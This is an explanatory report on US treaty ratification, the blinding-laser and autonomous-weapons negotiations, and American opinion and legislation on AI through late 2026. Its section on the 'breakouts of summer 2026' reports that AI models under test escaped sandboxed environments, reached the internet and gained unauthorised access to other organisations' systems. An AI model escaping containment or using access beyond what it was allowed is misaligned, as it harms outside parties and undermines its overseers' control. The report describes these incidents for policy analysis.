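Kreps and colleagues also list 15 major arms treaties since 1945. The Senate eventually approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed, a difference that is not statistically significant. Two of the Republican treaties, both on nuclear testing, were signed in the 1970s but not approved until 1990. The premium is clearer in the concessions presidents made. Kennedy, a Democrat, promised the Joint Chiefs more underground tests in 1963. Clinton offered six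 safeguards with the test ban, but the Senate still rejected it in 1999.

*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), another formal model, assumes that a hawk can renegotiate more effectively after an election because a hawk's threat to walk away is believable. If voters choose candidates with this in mind, then before the election a hawk may turn down a deal that would benefit both countries.

The findings may not apply to treaties that affect business. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups take part in arms control debates, whereas trade agreements involve many, and a president would then have to offer concessions to more people. The makers of CFCs and industrial chemicals had far more at stake in a treaty than any company had in New START.

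### What delays a treaty

Most treaties never face a dramatic vote, and the usual risk is that they are neglected. Kelley and Pevehouse (2015), in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, collected 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed, most of them after 1967. Presidents sent 320 of these to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years, and the Senate took another two years on average to consent. Some waited more than 40 years. The United States never finished ratifying about a quarter of the treaties.

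Earlier researchers had focused on senators' ideology. According to Kelley and Pevehouse, Krutz and Peake found in *Treaty Politics and the Rise of Executive Agreements* that a third of the senators or the chair of the Foreign Relations Committee can block a treaty, and that conservative chairs cause delay. David Auerswald and Forrest Maltzman found in 2003 that conservative senators were more likely to attach reservations.

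But some treaties stall even when enough senators support them. Clinton sent the Law of the Sea Convention to the Senate in 1994, and later presidents all listed it as a priority. At times more than two thirds of senators backed it, but two decades later the Senate had not consented. Kelley and Pevehouse explain such cases by opportunity cost, the value of what else the Senate could do with the time. A few opponents, too few to defeat a treaty, can threaten to take up so much time that its supporters prefer to pass a domestic bill instead. Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican who favoured several stalled treaties, said in 2009 that leaders of both parties avoided forcing votes for this reason.

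If this is right, a president with many allies in Congress should send fewer treaties to the Senate, because he could be passing domestic laws instead. Kelley and Pevehouse tested the idea with survival models, which estimate how long something takes while accounting for cases that have not finished. The factors below were all associated with longer delays.

| Factor | Stage it slowed | Estimated effect |
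|---|---|---|
| President's party holds more seats in Congress | Sending the treaty to the Senate | About 25% longer for a typical (one standard deviation) increase |
| President is more popular | Sending the treaty to the Senate | Longer |
| No presidential election that year | Senate consent | About 40% longer |
| Treaty requires a new domestic law | Senate consent | About 40% longer |
| Committee chair is more conservative | Senate consent | Nearly 40% longer for a typical increase |

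Converting one of these percentages into years, Kelley and Pevehouse estimate that a treaty that requires a new law waits about six years longer for consent. That estimate is for a human rights treaty, the slowest kind in the Senate, so the delay would be shorter for most treaties. They found no clear difference in waiting time between arms control and environmental treaties.

The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, 5.5 in midterm years and 4.2 in other years. Kelley and Pevehouse think this is because domestic lawmaking slows down before a presidential election, which leaves more time for treaties. They found no difference between a president's final year and a year when he was running again, which counts against the explanation that outgoing presidents want a legacy.

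Their evidence for opportunity cost is indirect because they inferred it from calendars and seat counts, without observing senators weigh a treaty against a bill. The president's strength in Congress had no statistically significant effect of its own on the Senate stage. Their data include the 32 signed treaties that presidents held back, which a study of votes alone would miss, but leave out treaties that diplomats never tried to negotiate.

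The theory suggests that popularity may not help a treaty much. Senators debated the Montreal Protocol for two minutes, so approving it took little of their time. A State Department official told Kelley, "Treaties don't have a constituency."

### Fewer treaties, more agreements of other kinds

The Senate approved an average of just over 15 treaties a year between 1930 and 1999, according to Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?*. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) shows that presidents have since sent it far fewer.

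| President | Treaties submitted to the Senate |
|---|---|
| Clinton | About 23 a year |
| George W. Bush | About 12 a year |
| Obama | About 5 a year |
| Trump, first three and a half years | 5 in total |

Executive agreements outnumbered treaties long before this decline, and have made up well over 90 percent of American international agreements since the late 1930s. Policy Interns (2012), a blog, quotes a count by Krutz and Peake of 15,894 agreements between 1946 and 1999, of which 912 were treaties. Many of the others were routine, but some dealt with alliances, troops abroad or weapons programmes.

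To study how executive agreements were made, Hathaway and colleagues sued the State Department and obtained 5,689 memos it had sent to Congress with the agreements between 1989 and 2017. The laws that authorised such agreements in advance usually gave the president little specific guidance, and neither legislators nor the public necessarily knew of an agreement before it became binding. The researchers concluded that the department's reports to Congress were probably incomplete and that an appreciable number of agreements had a doubtful legal basis.

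More recently, presidents have relied on promises that are not legally binding. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) argues that these promises increasingly overshadow treaties and executive agreements, and include many of the most consequential recent deals. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* lists the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the American pledge under the Paris climate agreement as likely examples.

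Polarisation is one cause of the shift. *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* (2012) combines statistical analysis of several presidents with a study of New START, and finds that conservative opposition influenced Obama's decisions about when to use a treaty. In December 2012 the Senate rejected a convention on the rights of people with disabilities. The vote was 61 to 38 in favour, five short of the required two thirds. John Kerry, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had expected it to pass quickly, according to *Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*, an account by a former committee staff member.

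Part of the decline happened before any senator was involved, so the falling numbers do not prove that the Senate has become hostile to every treaty. Kelley and Pevehouse found that the United States signed at least four multilateral treaties every year until 2003, but only one in each of three later years and none in 2008. Diplomats may have expected defeat and given up, or had fewer treaties to negotiate. A simple count also gives a minor fisheries amendment the same weight as a nuclear treaty.

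### Experiments on agreements about AI

Historical polls seldom show which part of a treaty people like, but conjoint experiments can. Researchers show people pairs of imaginary proposals, vary the features at random and ask which proposal they prefer. Because of the randomization, if people choose proposals with one feature more often, that feature must be the reason.

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports such an experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally. The proposals covered AI at work, in policing and in war.

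Safety had the largest effect in the experiment. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56 to 44. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, though it was stronger for AI in war, and it appeared in just five of the seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, yet an AI treaty would depend heavily on both countries.

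Across the seven countries, people on average rated even the less popular options above the middle of the scale, so preferring one option did not mean opposing the others. Americans might accept national rules, international rules or both. Left-right ideology made no difference to the kind of rules people wanted, but people who thought AI was risky cared more about safety.

Another American survey, reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), had results more favourable to international bodies. Respondents considered American dominance in AI very important and strongly disliked the idea of Chinese dominance, but they preferred multinational bodies and partnerships between governments and companies to other ways of governing AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not necessarily conflict. Trust may matter as much as the level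 of government. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* (Li, 2026) found that rivalry between countries affects whom people trust to govern AI, although people who favour international cooperation have more trust in a wide range of organisations, including those of rival countries.

These findings do not show how people would judge a particular treaty. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals did not vary in which countries would take part, how inspectors would check compliance or what the rules would cost, which were the main subjects of dispute over the test bans and Kyoto. People may also reject limits on their own country alone but accept a deal that also binds a rival, as many Americans did over H-bomb tests in 1955. A question about rules in general could miss this difference.

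A small piece of evidence from 2026 resembles the 1955 result. *AI message testing August 2026*, a report by the consultancy Engagious, describes some conservative men who worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated its own AI. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. Message testing can reveal how people reason, but not how common that reasoning is among voters.

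Support also varies with the question. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that between 59 and 78 percent of likely voters favoured federal oversight of advanced AI, depending on which of eight versions of the question the pollsters used. The versions differed in substance as well as wording, so wording alone does not explain the 19-point range.

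Even a steady majority may have little influence on senators. Kelley and Pevehouse note that about 70 percent of Americans still supported the International Criminal Court in 2012, long after its creation, but senators who opposed joining saw no reason to change their minds because they knew the issue would not decide their elections. An experiment can measure which agreement people prefer, but not whether a senator would lose votes by rejecting it.

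## Banning weapons before they are used: blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, 1995–2026

A treaty can fail before any legislature votes on it if the governments drafting it cannot agree on a text. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that governments consider especially cruel or indiscriminate. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people. By November 2026, after more than a decade of discussing weapons that choose their own targets, they still had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

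### The campaign against blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. By the 1980s engineers were also working on lasers meant to blind soldiers by burning their retinas. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, then raised the subject at the United Nations. They made no progress at first because most governments knew nothing about such weapons and took them for science fiction, and others saw no urgency.

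Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four meetings of experts, including eye doctors, psychologists and laser specialists, to gather evidence. Campaigners used this work to argue that doctors could not repair laser damage to the eye and that sudden blindness often caused severe psychological harm. Supporters of a ban also pointed out that many countries still executed criminals but none blinded them as a punishment. Defenders of the weapons replied that it was better to lose one's sight than one's life, much as defenders of gas had argued in 1926. But armies would probably have used lasers alongside guns and bombs rather than in place of them, so there was no reason to expect fewer deaths.

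Campaigners had no soldiers blinded by lasers to show, so they compared the weapons to the gas that had blinded men in the First World War, as the ICRC did in a 1994 pamphlet. The American group Human Rights Watch and organisations that worked with blind people joined the campaign. In early 1995 manufacturers advertised two blinding lasers, one of them Chinese, and officials could no longer dismiss the weapons as a distant possibility. Campaigners mainly addressed officials, and there is little sign that the public followed the campaign.

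### The Pentagon changes its position

The American armed forces were developing blinding lasers, and the Pentagon at first opposed a ban. Human Rights Watch lobbied hard for one in Washington. In September 1995 the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers meant to blind people permanently and would support negotiations. The Pentagon also cancelled a programme to develop them, but it would accept a ban only on deliberate blinding, not on accidental injuries from lasers with other purposes.

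The final text followed this distinction. At a review conference in Vienna on 13 October 1995, the parties added a fourth protocol to the convention. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to eyes behind ordinary glasses, even if the weapons also have other combat functions. The protocol defines permanent blindness as incurable and seriously disabling loss of vision, and sets the threshold for serious disability at vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes open. A person with 20/200 vision must be 20 feet away to see what most people can see from 200.

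The protocol forbids parties to use blinding lasers or transfer them to anyone. It does not forbid building or storing them, and no inspectors check compliance. Armies may still use range-finders, lasers that destroy optical equipment and lasers that dazzle people briefly, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident, but they must take feasible precautions to prevent this.

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998, six months after the twentieth state consented to it. Clinton sent it to the Senate in January 1997, but the Senate did not consent until September 2008, and the United States ratified it in January 2009. The Pentagon had accepted the ban 13 years earlier, so the delay probably had more to do with neglect than with opposition. Kelley and Pevehouse found that treaties are usually neglected.

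Writers often describe this, with rough accuracy, as the first ban since the nineteenth century on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. The weapons already existed, however. Britain had sent ships to the Falklands in 1982 with a laser meant to dazzle Argentine pilots, though their crews did not use it in action. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale and the American army was developing another. Delegates in Vienna therefore knew much more about lasers than Captain Mahan had known about gas shells in 1899. They acted late enough to take the danger seriously, but before any army depended on the weapon.

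### Ten years of talks about autonomous weapons

Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to the Turkish news site Anews. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a person decides when they fire. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

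In 2013 the convention's parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A majority soon wanted to give the group a stronger mandate, but a few countries blocked this at a meeting in November 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018), a campaign group.

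The review conference of December 2021 also failed to open negotiations, and Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed major military powers. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) lists Russia, India and the United States among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty. American officials had argued that autonomous weapons might be more precise than other weapons. If so, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, but no one could know whether this was true without seeing the weapons in use. In 1899, Crozier had made a similar argument for bombing from the air.

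In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called for a legal instrument by 2026. The next month the parties told the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its" nature (United Nations, 2025). This let the group work for three years without deciding whether it was writing a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) suggests that the long schedule was meant to keep the subject away from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, so this is an opponent's interpretation of the motive. But 164 states had just backed the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, more than belonged to the convention.

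Support for negotiations within the convention then grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament programme. During one session in 2026, the number rose from over 40 to over 70, partly because a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By September 2026 it was 76, 70 of them parties to the convention.

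### The experts' report

In December 2025 the expert group provisionally agreed to describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after negotiations that ran past midnight.

The report says that states need human control and judgement to comply with international law, and it includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some other countries insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). They removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. They also limited the text to the laws of war, leaving out human rights law and other international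 law. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, adds that Russia and the United States forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI.

Campaigners still considered the report a good enough starting point. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked the November review conference to allow one year to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

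### Five days in Geneva

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the review conference, Monday 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations, and early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) documents how the wording changed.

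| Time | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or only "consider and formulate", with both options in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
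| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Until early on Saturday, supporters of a treaty made most of their concessions on its legal form. They gave up the word "protocol" and any promise that the result would be binding. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", so the supporters dropped those words too.

The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. Both are accurate, but any party will be able to block a binding protocol in 2028, as it could in 2026.

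### Who weakened the text?

Reporters agree that Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed a commitment to binding rules, but they divide the responsibility differently.

Løvold, who works for Lex International, an organisation that advocates a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for gradually weakening the text. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition, although it lists Russia, the United States and Israel among the countries against binding rules. An Associated Press report on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), says that advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia". *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026), in Paraguay's ABC Color, jointly blames Russia,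 the United States and Israel for blocking the talks.

Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of deliberately stalling and acting in bad faith, but said American delegates looked for a statement that everyone could accept, according to a Romanian summary, Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. A Ukrainian summary, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, makes the same contrast but also mentions an American proposal to take five years over a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected that timetable, saying that governments can agree a whole treaty in 15 months.

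These accounts are consistent if we separate the countries' aims from their tactics. The United States, like Russia, did not want a binding treaty, but it seems to have been willing to help write a weak compromise, while Russia resisted even that. Israel's role is the least clear, because Løvold's account of the edits does not mention it. The Russian delegates reportedly insisted that they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Other diplomats suspected a two-level game of the kind Putnam described, but nobody in Geneva could check whether Moscow's limits were real.

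Other governments may also have been glad to let Russia object. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement, but also says that European and NATO countries supported a new protocol or were open to one. China and Iran said they were open to one too. A government can easily say it would accept a protocol when it expects another government to block it, so the count of about 100 supporters may overstate how many would ratify one.

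### Why lasers and not autonomous weapons?

Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons differed most in their expected military value, as Scharre and Lamberth's work would suggest. By 1995 most governments thought blinding lasers would add little in battle, and the Pentagon was prepared to cancel its programme. The United States, Russia and other arms producers now expect autonomous weapons to be central to future wars. A drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and one soldier can supervise many of them.

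Autonomous weapons were also harder to define, which made agreement harder. The laser protocol covers only weapons designed to blind, so negotiators could ban those without restricting other military lasers. Autonomy, however, is a function that many useful weapons share. ABC Color notes that autonomous weapons can include tanks, submarines and systems that shoot down aircraft or missiles. A broad ban might cover defences that navies consider essential, while a narrow one might exempt most attack drones. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance, because a drone that needs human approval to fire may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of software. The parties accepted the laser ban without inspectors, but they had much less to lose if someone cheated.

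Existing use of a weapon can both help and hinder a campaign to ban it. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, and many drones in Ukraine steer themselves over the last 500 metres. Campaigners against blinding lasers had no comparable evidence. But the Sudanese figure covers all drones, including ones that people controlled throughout, and outsiders often can't tell how much a human was involved in a particular attack. ABC News reports that activists know of autonomous strikes only in select instances. Armies that already use autonomous weapons also have units, suppliers and tactics to protect. While the ban on blinding lasers threatened a few development projects, a ban on these weapons could affect soldiers who are fighting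 now.

Timing may therefore explain some of the difference in military value. In 2014, when the talks began, fewer armies relied on autonomous functions, and opponents of a ban objected that nobody knew what the weapons would be like. By 2026 governments knew more, but several had invested heavily. A ban might have passed at some point in between, as the ban on blinding lasers did in 1995, but the record of the talks doesn't show such a period, since Russia and the United States were already resisting a stronger mandate in 2018.

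### What the consensus rule did

Both attempts required consensus, which gave weight to the objections of a few countries, but that rule alone cannot explain why only one succeeded. The Pentagon's doubts in 1995 led to a narrower ban that the United States could accept, whereas no compromise on a binding treaty would have satisfied Russia in 2026.

A two-thirds majority rule might have changed the result. If all 128 parties had voted, the proposal would have needed 86 votes. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, though some may not have been parties. In September, about 92 percent of the states calling for negotiations were parties. If that share held in November, at least 87 of the supporters could have voted, and the proposal would have passed narrowly. But a vote could not have made Russia or the United States ratify the protocol.

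Consensus has advantages for a treaty's supporters too. When a text is adopted by consensus, the countries that make the weapons have at least acquiesced to it, and the laser protocol did eventually bind the United States. The convention's parties also tightened their rules on landmines in 1996 and added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, though neither change banned a class of weapon. Antena 3's report that the convention has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years is therefore slightly too harsh.

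The public had few ways to influence the talks in Geneva. A delegation with a veto answers to its own government, so majorities in other countries cannot overrule it. The conference also held many of its discussions behind closed doors, which Stop Killer Robots complained about. On the last day, Egypt's delegates shouted at the president because countries that had not joined the convention were excluded.

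A weak text can be useful later. In 1868 governments meeting in St Petersburg banned explosive bullets in wars among themselves. Britain later developed expanding bullets and argued that the ban did not cover them. Other governments cited the 1868 declaration against Britain at The Hague in 1899, and Britain accepted a ban on expanding bullets in 1907. The experts' report of September 2026 might help support a future treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way, inside or outside the convention.

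### The landmine route

The Vienna conference that banned blinding lasers in 1995 failed to agree on landmines. Armies worldwide used mines, and in 1996 the convention's parties agreed only to restrict them. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, then invited governments to write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention and sign it in Ottawa by the end of 1997.

The negotiations needed only the countries that wanted a ban, and their rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines defending South Korea, and decided not to sign when the other countries refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which took effect in March 1999. Unlike the laser protocol, the treaty was famous. Newspapers had shown Princess Diana walking through an Angolan minefield in January 1997, and the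 campaign for the ban won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Public attention helped persuade many governments, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out.

Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues identify four changes from the CCW's procedure: governments committed to a goal before the talks began, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and let campaign groups take part. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories to the resulting treaty, not including the United States, Russia or China, and recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons. They expect the standard to spread even to countries that do not sign, because using the weapons would damage a country's reputation. Russia and Ukraine have nevertheless both used cluster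 munitions openly.

Fortune (2021) reported that campaigners were already citing the mine and cluster munition treaties as models. Campaigners have also suggested using the General Assembly, which could open negotiations by vote. Such a vote might fail even though 163 states supported the October 2026 resolution, because they endorsed talks on "an instrument" and some might withdraw their support if it had to be binding.

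Even without the major powers, the more than 160 countries that joined the mine treaty have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. But the treaty's weakness became obvious after Russia, which had never joined, laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, arguing that they could not give up a weapon that Russia might use against them. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. The treaty requires only six months' notice, and all five were out by February 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

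Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country at war remains bound until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no provision for suspending it.

A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States would leave its parties in a similar position. The pressure to withdraw might be greater, since a country can partly replace mines with artillery and fences but might find nothing to replace drones that keep flying when their signals are jammed. But most of the mine treaty's parties have no hostile neighbour with a large stock of mines, and they have stayed. A treaty like this can probably last among countries that don't expect to fight a non-member, which excludes many of the countries most likely to use the weapons.

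## Public opinion, incidents and Congress on AI, 2023–2026

For years, people who wanted to limit advanced AI were warning about systems that nobody had built, much as campaigners against blinding lasers in 1995 had no blinded soldiers to show. In the summer of 2026, AI systems under test at three American companies broke into other organisations' computers. In September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Most Americans say they want AI regulated, but many of them voted that month on the building of data centres.

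### What the experts dispute

In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months, but the laboratories carried on. That May, Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

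Not all AI researchers agreed with these signers. Later in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put it at 10 percent or more. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. He doubts that the methods behind today's chatbots will lead to human-level intelligence, and he expects that engineers will be able to make more capable systems safe.

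The same split appears in 2026 among people who want the same law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two of the AI company employees who endorsed the ban. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considered an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly. Hinton, whom Sanders likes to quote, puts the chance of extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. People with any of these views can support a ban, so a long list of supporters does not show that experts agree on how great the danger is.

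Sanders has overstated how much scientists agree. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he told the Senate that most scientists believe AI could become smarter than people "in the very near future". The researchers in the 2023 survey collectively gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Many have probably shortened their forecasts since, but that is a guess.

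### The breakouts of summer 2026

In July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other publicly available services. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists similar cases at two more companies. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments belonging to outside firms and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. At Meta, a mistake in setting up a test gave a model internet access, and the model hacked another company.

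Experts who fear a loss of control can point out that in these incidents AI systems did real damage to outsiders without anyone telling them to. Sceptics can reply that this is a familiar computer security problem, since engineers misconfigured some of the tests and better isolation would have stopped the break-ins. None of the incidents came close to testing whether an AI system could disempower humanity, but they did weaken an older objection that AI systems acting against their developers' wishes were science fiction.

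In a December speech, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Sanders said Australia's prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had hacked into the country's healthcare system. He quoted the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying that there were more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also listed recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and a multi-day outage of a classified system at the National Security Agency. These are different kinds of evidence, because a person may be using AI as a tool in an AI-assisted attack, and an outage can have an ordinary cause.

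### Did the breach change anyone's position?

The breach quickly gave Sanders new arguments. In August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the letter, published by his Senate office, he reminded Meta and OpenAI that they had promised in 2025 to stop development if their systems reached a "critical" level of risk and they lacked adequate safeguards. He also quoted the head of the CIA calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". On 3 September he announced his bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

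Interest also spread beyond the left. That month, ten House members from both parties cited agents that had escaped controlled environments and asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Several possible 2028 presidential candidates hurried out their own proposals.

But much of this had begun before July. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on AI data centres in March. By early June, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted an AI bill, and President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models. Anthropic had already said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced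 work. The incidents probably hastened this debate, and they made a total ban easier to propose, but they had not led to a law by December.

It is harder to tell whether they changed public opinion. Giella (2026) writes in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that public sentiment towards AI dipped after the midterms, but gives no earlier result from the same question. The H-bomb polls of the 1950s showed that a change of wording alone can produce an apparent swing. Support for some kind of regulation may also have already been too high to rise much. The 97 percent figure Sanders has used appears to come from a 2025 Gallup survey, a year before the breach.

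### Tracing the poll numbers

Sanders wrote in a column for The Atlantic that 91 percent of Americans think AI needs safeguards, 74 percent do not trust the heads of AI companies and 73 percent fear that the technology could threaten human survival. The Ukrainian site inshe.tv, which summarised the column, does not give the pollster, date or question behind these numbers. Until someone matches them to a published survey, they are unverified claims by a campaigner. The wording could matter a great deal, especially for the last figure, because a person who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of AI ending humanity could truthfully agree that it "could" do so.

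Other recent figures have a named pollster, but news reports seldom print the full poll question. Those in the table come from Giella, the Hindustan Times, inshe.tv, BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* and Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026).

| Finding | Pollster | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About two in three see at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico | Belief in the danger |
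| 73% fear AI could threaten human survival | Not named | Belief in the danger |
| 97% want AI safety regulated, and 70% think AI is moving too fast | Semafor and Gallup | Support for rules in general |
| 91% think AI needs safeguards | Not named | Support for rules in general |
| 81% think Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI | Not named | Support for rules in general |
| 70% oppose AI data centres in their area, nearly half of all respondents strongly | Gallup | Support for a local restriction |
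| Cost of living and government corruption among voters' top concerns | AP | Salience |

The Politico result makes Sanders's 73 percent believable because the two figures are close. It is also more useful, because people at least had to judge the size of the risk to call it "moderate."

None of these figures measures awareness as Gallup did in 1955 and 1961, when it asked Americans to explain what fallout was. A respondent can rate the risk from advanced AI without having heard of it before the call. Trump has made the vocabulary more confusing. In September he told the UN General Assembly that American documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded that he did not know "superintelligence" already had a narrower meaning. If the new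 usage spreads, some people may think a poll question about banning superintelligence refers to the chatbot on their phone.

Support for rules is broad but vague. People who want companies to label AI-generated pictures and people who want to close the laboratories can both say that AI needs safeguards. None of the questions in the table mentions a treaty, and in Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 experiment, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. The 97 percent figure is not evidence of support for a ban, let alone one that foreign inspectors help to enforce.

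The evidence conflicts on how much voters cared about AI. Scripps News's report on the AP's poll of midterm voters listed the cost of living and corruption among the top concerns and did not mention AI. Trump thought the war with Iran and fuel prices might have hurt his party. However, Sanders said that voters "in every part of this country" had responded well to candidates who opposed the advance of AI, according to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*. Common Dreams (2026) wrote during the campaign that data centres had come to dominate the election season. These accounts are easier to reconcile if voters cared more about data centres than about superintelligence.

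### Votes on data centres

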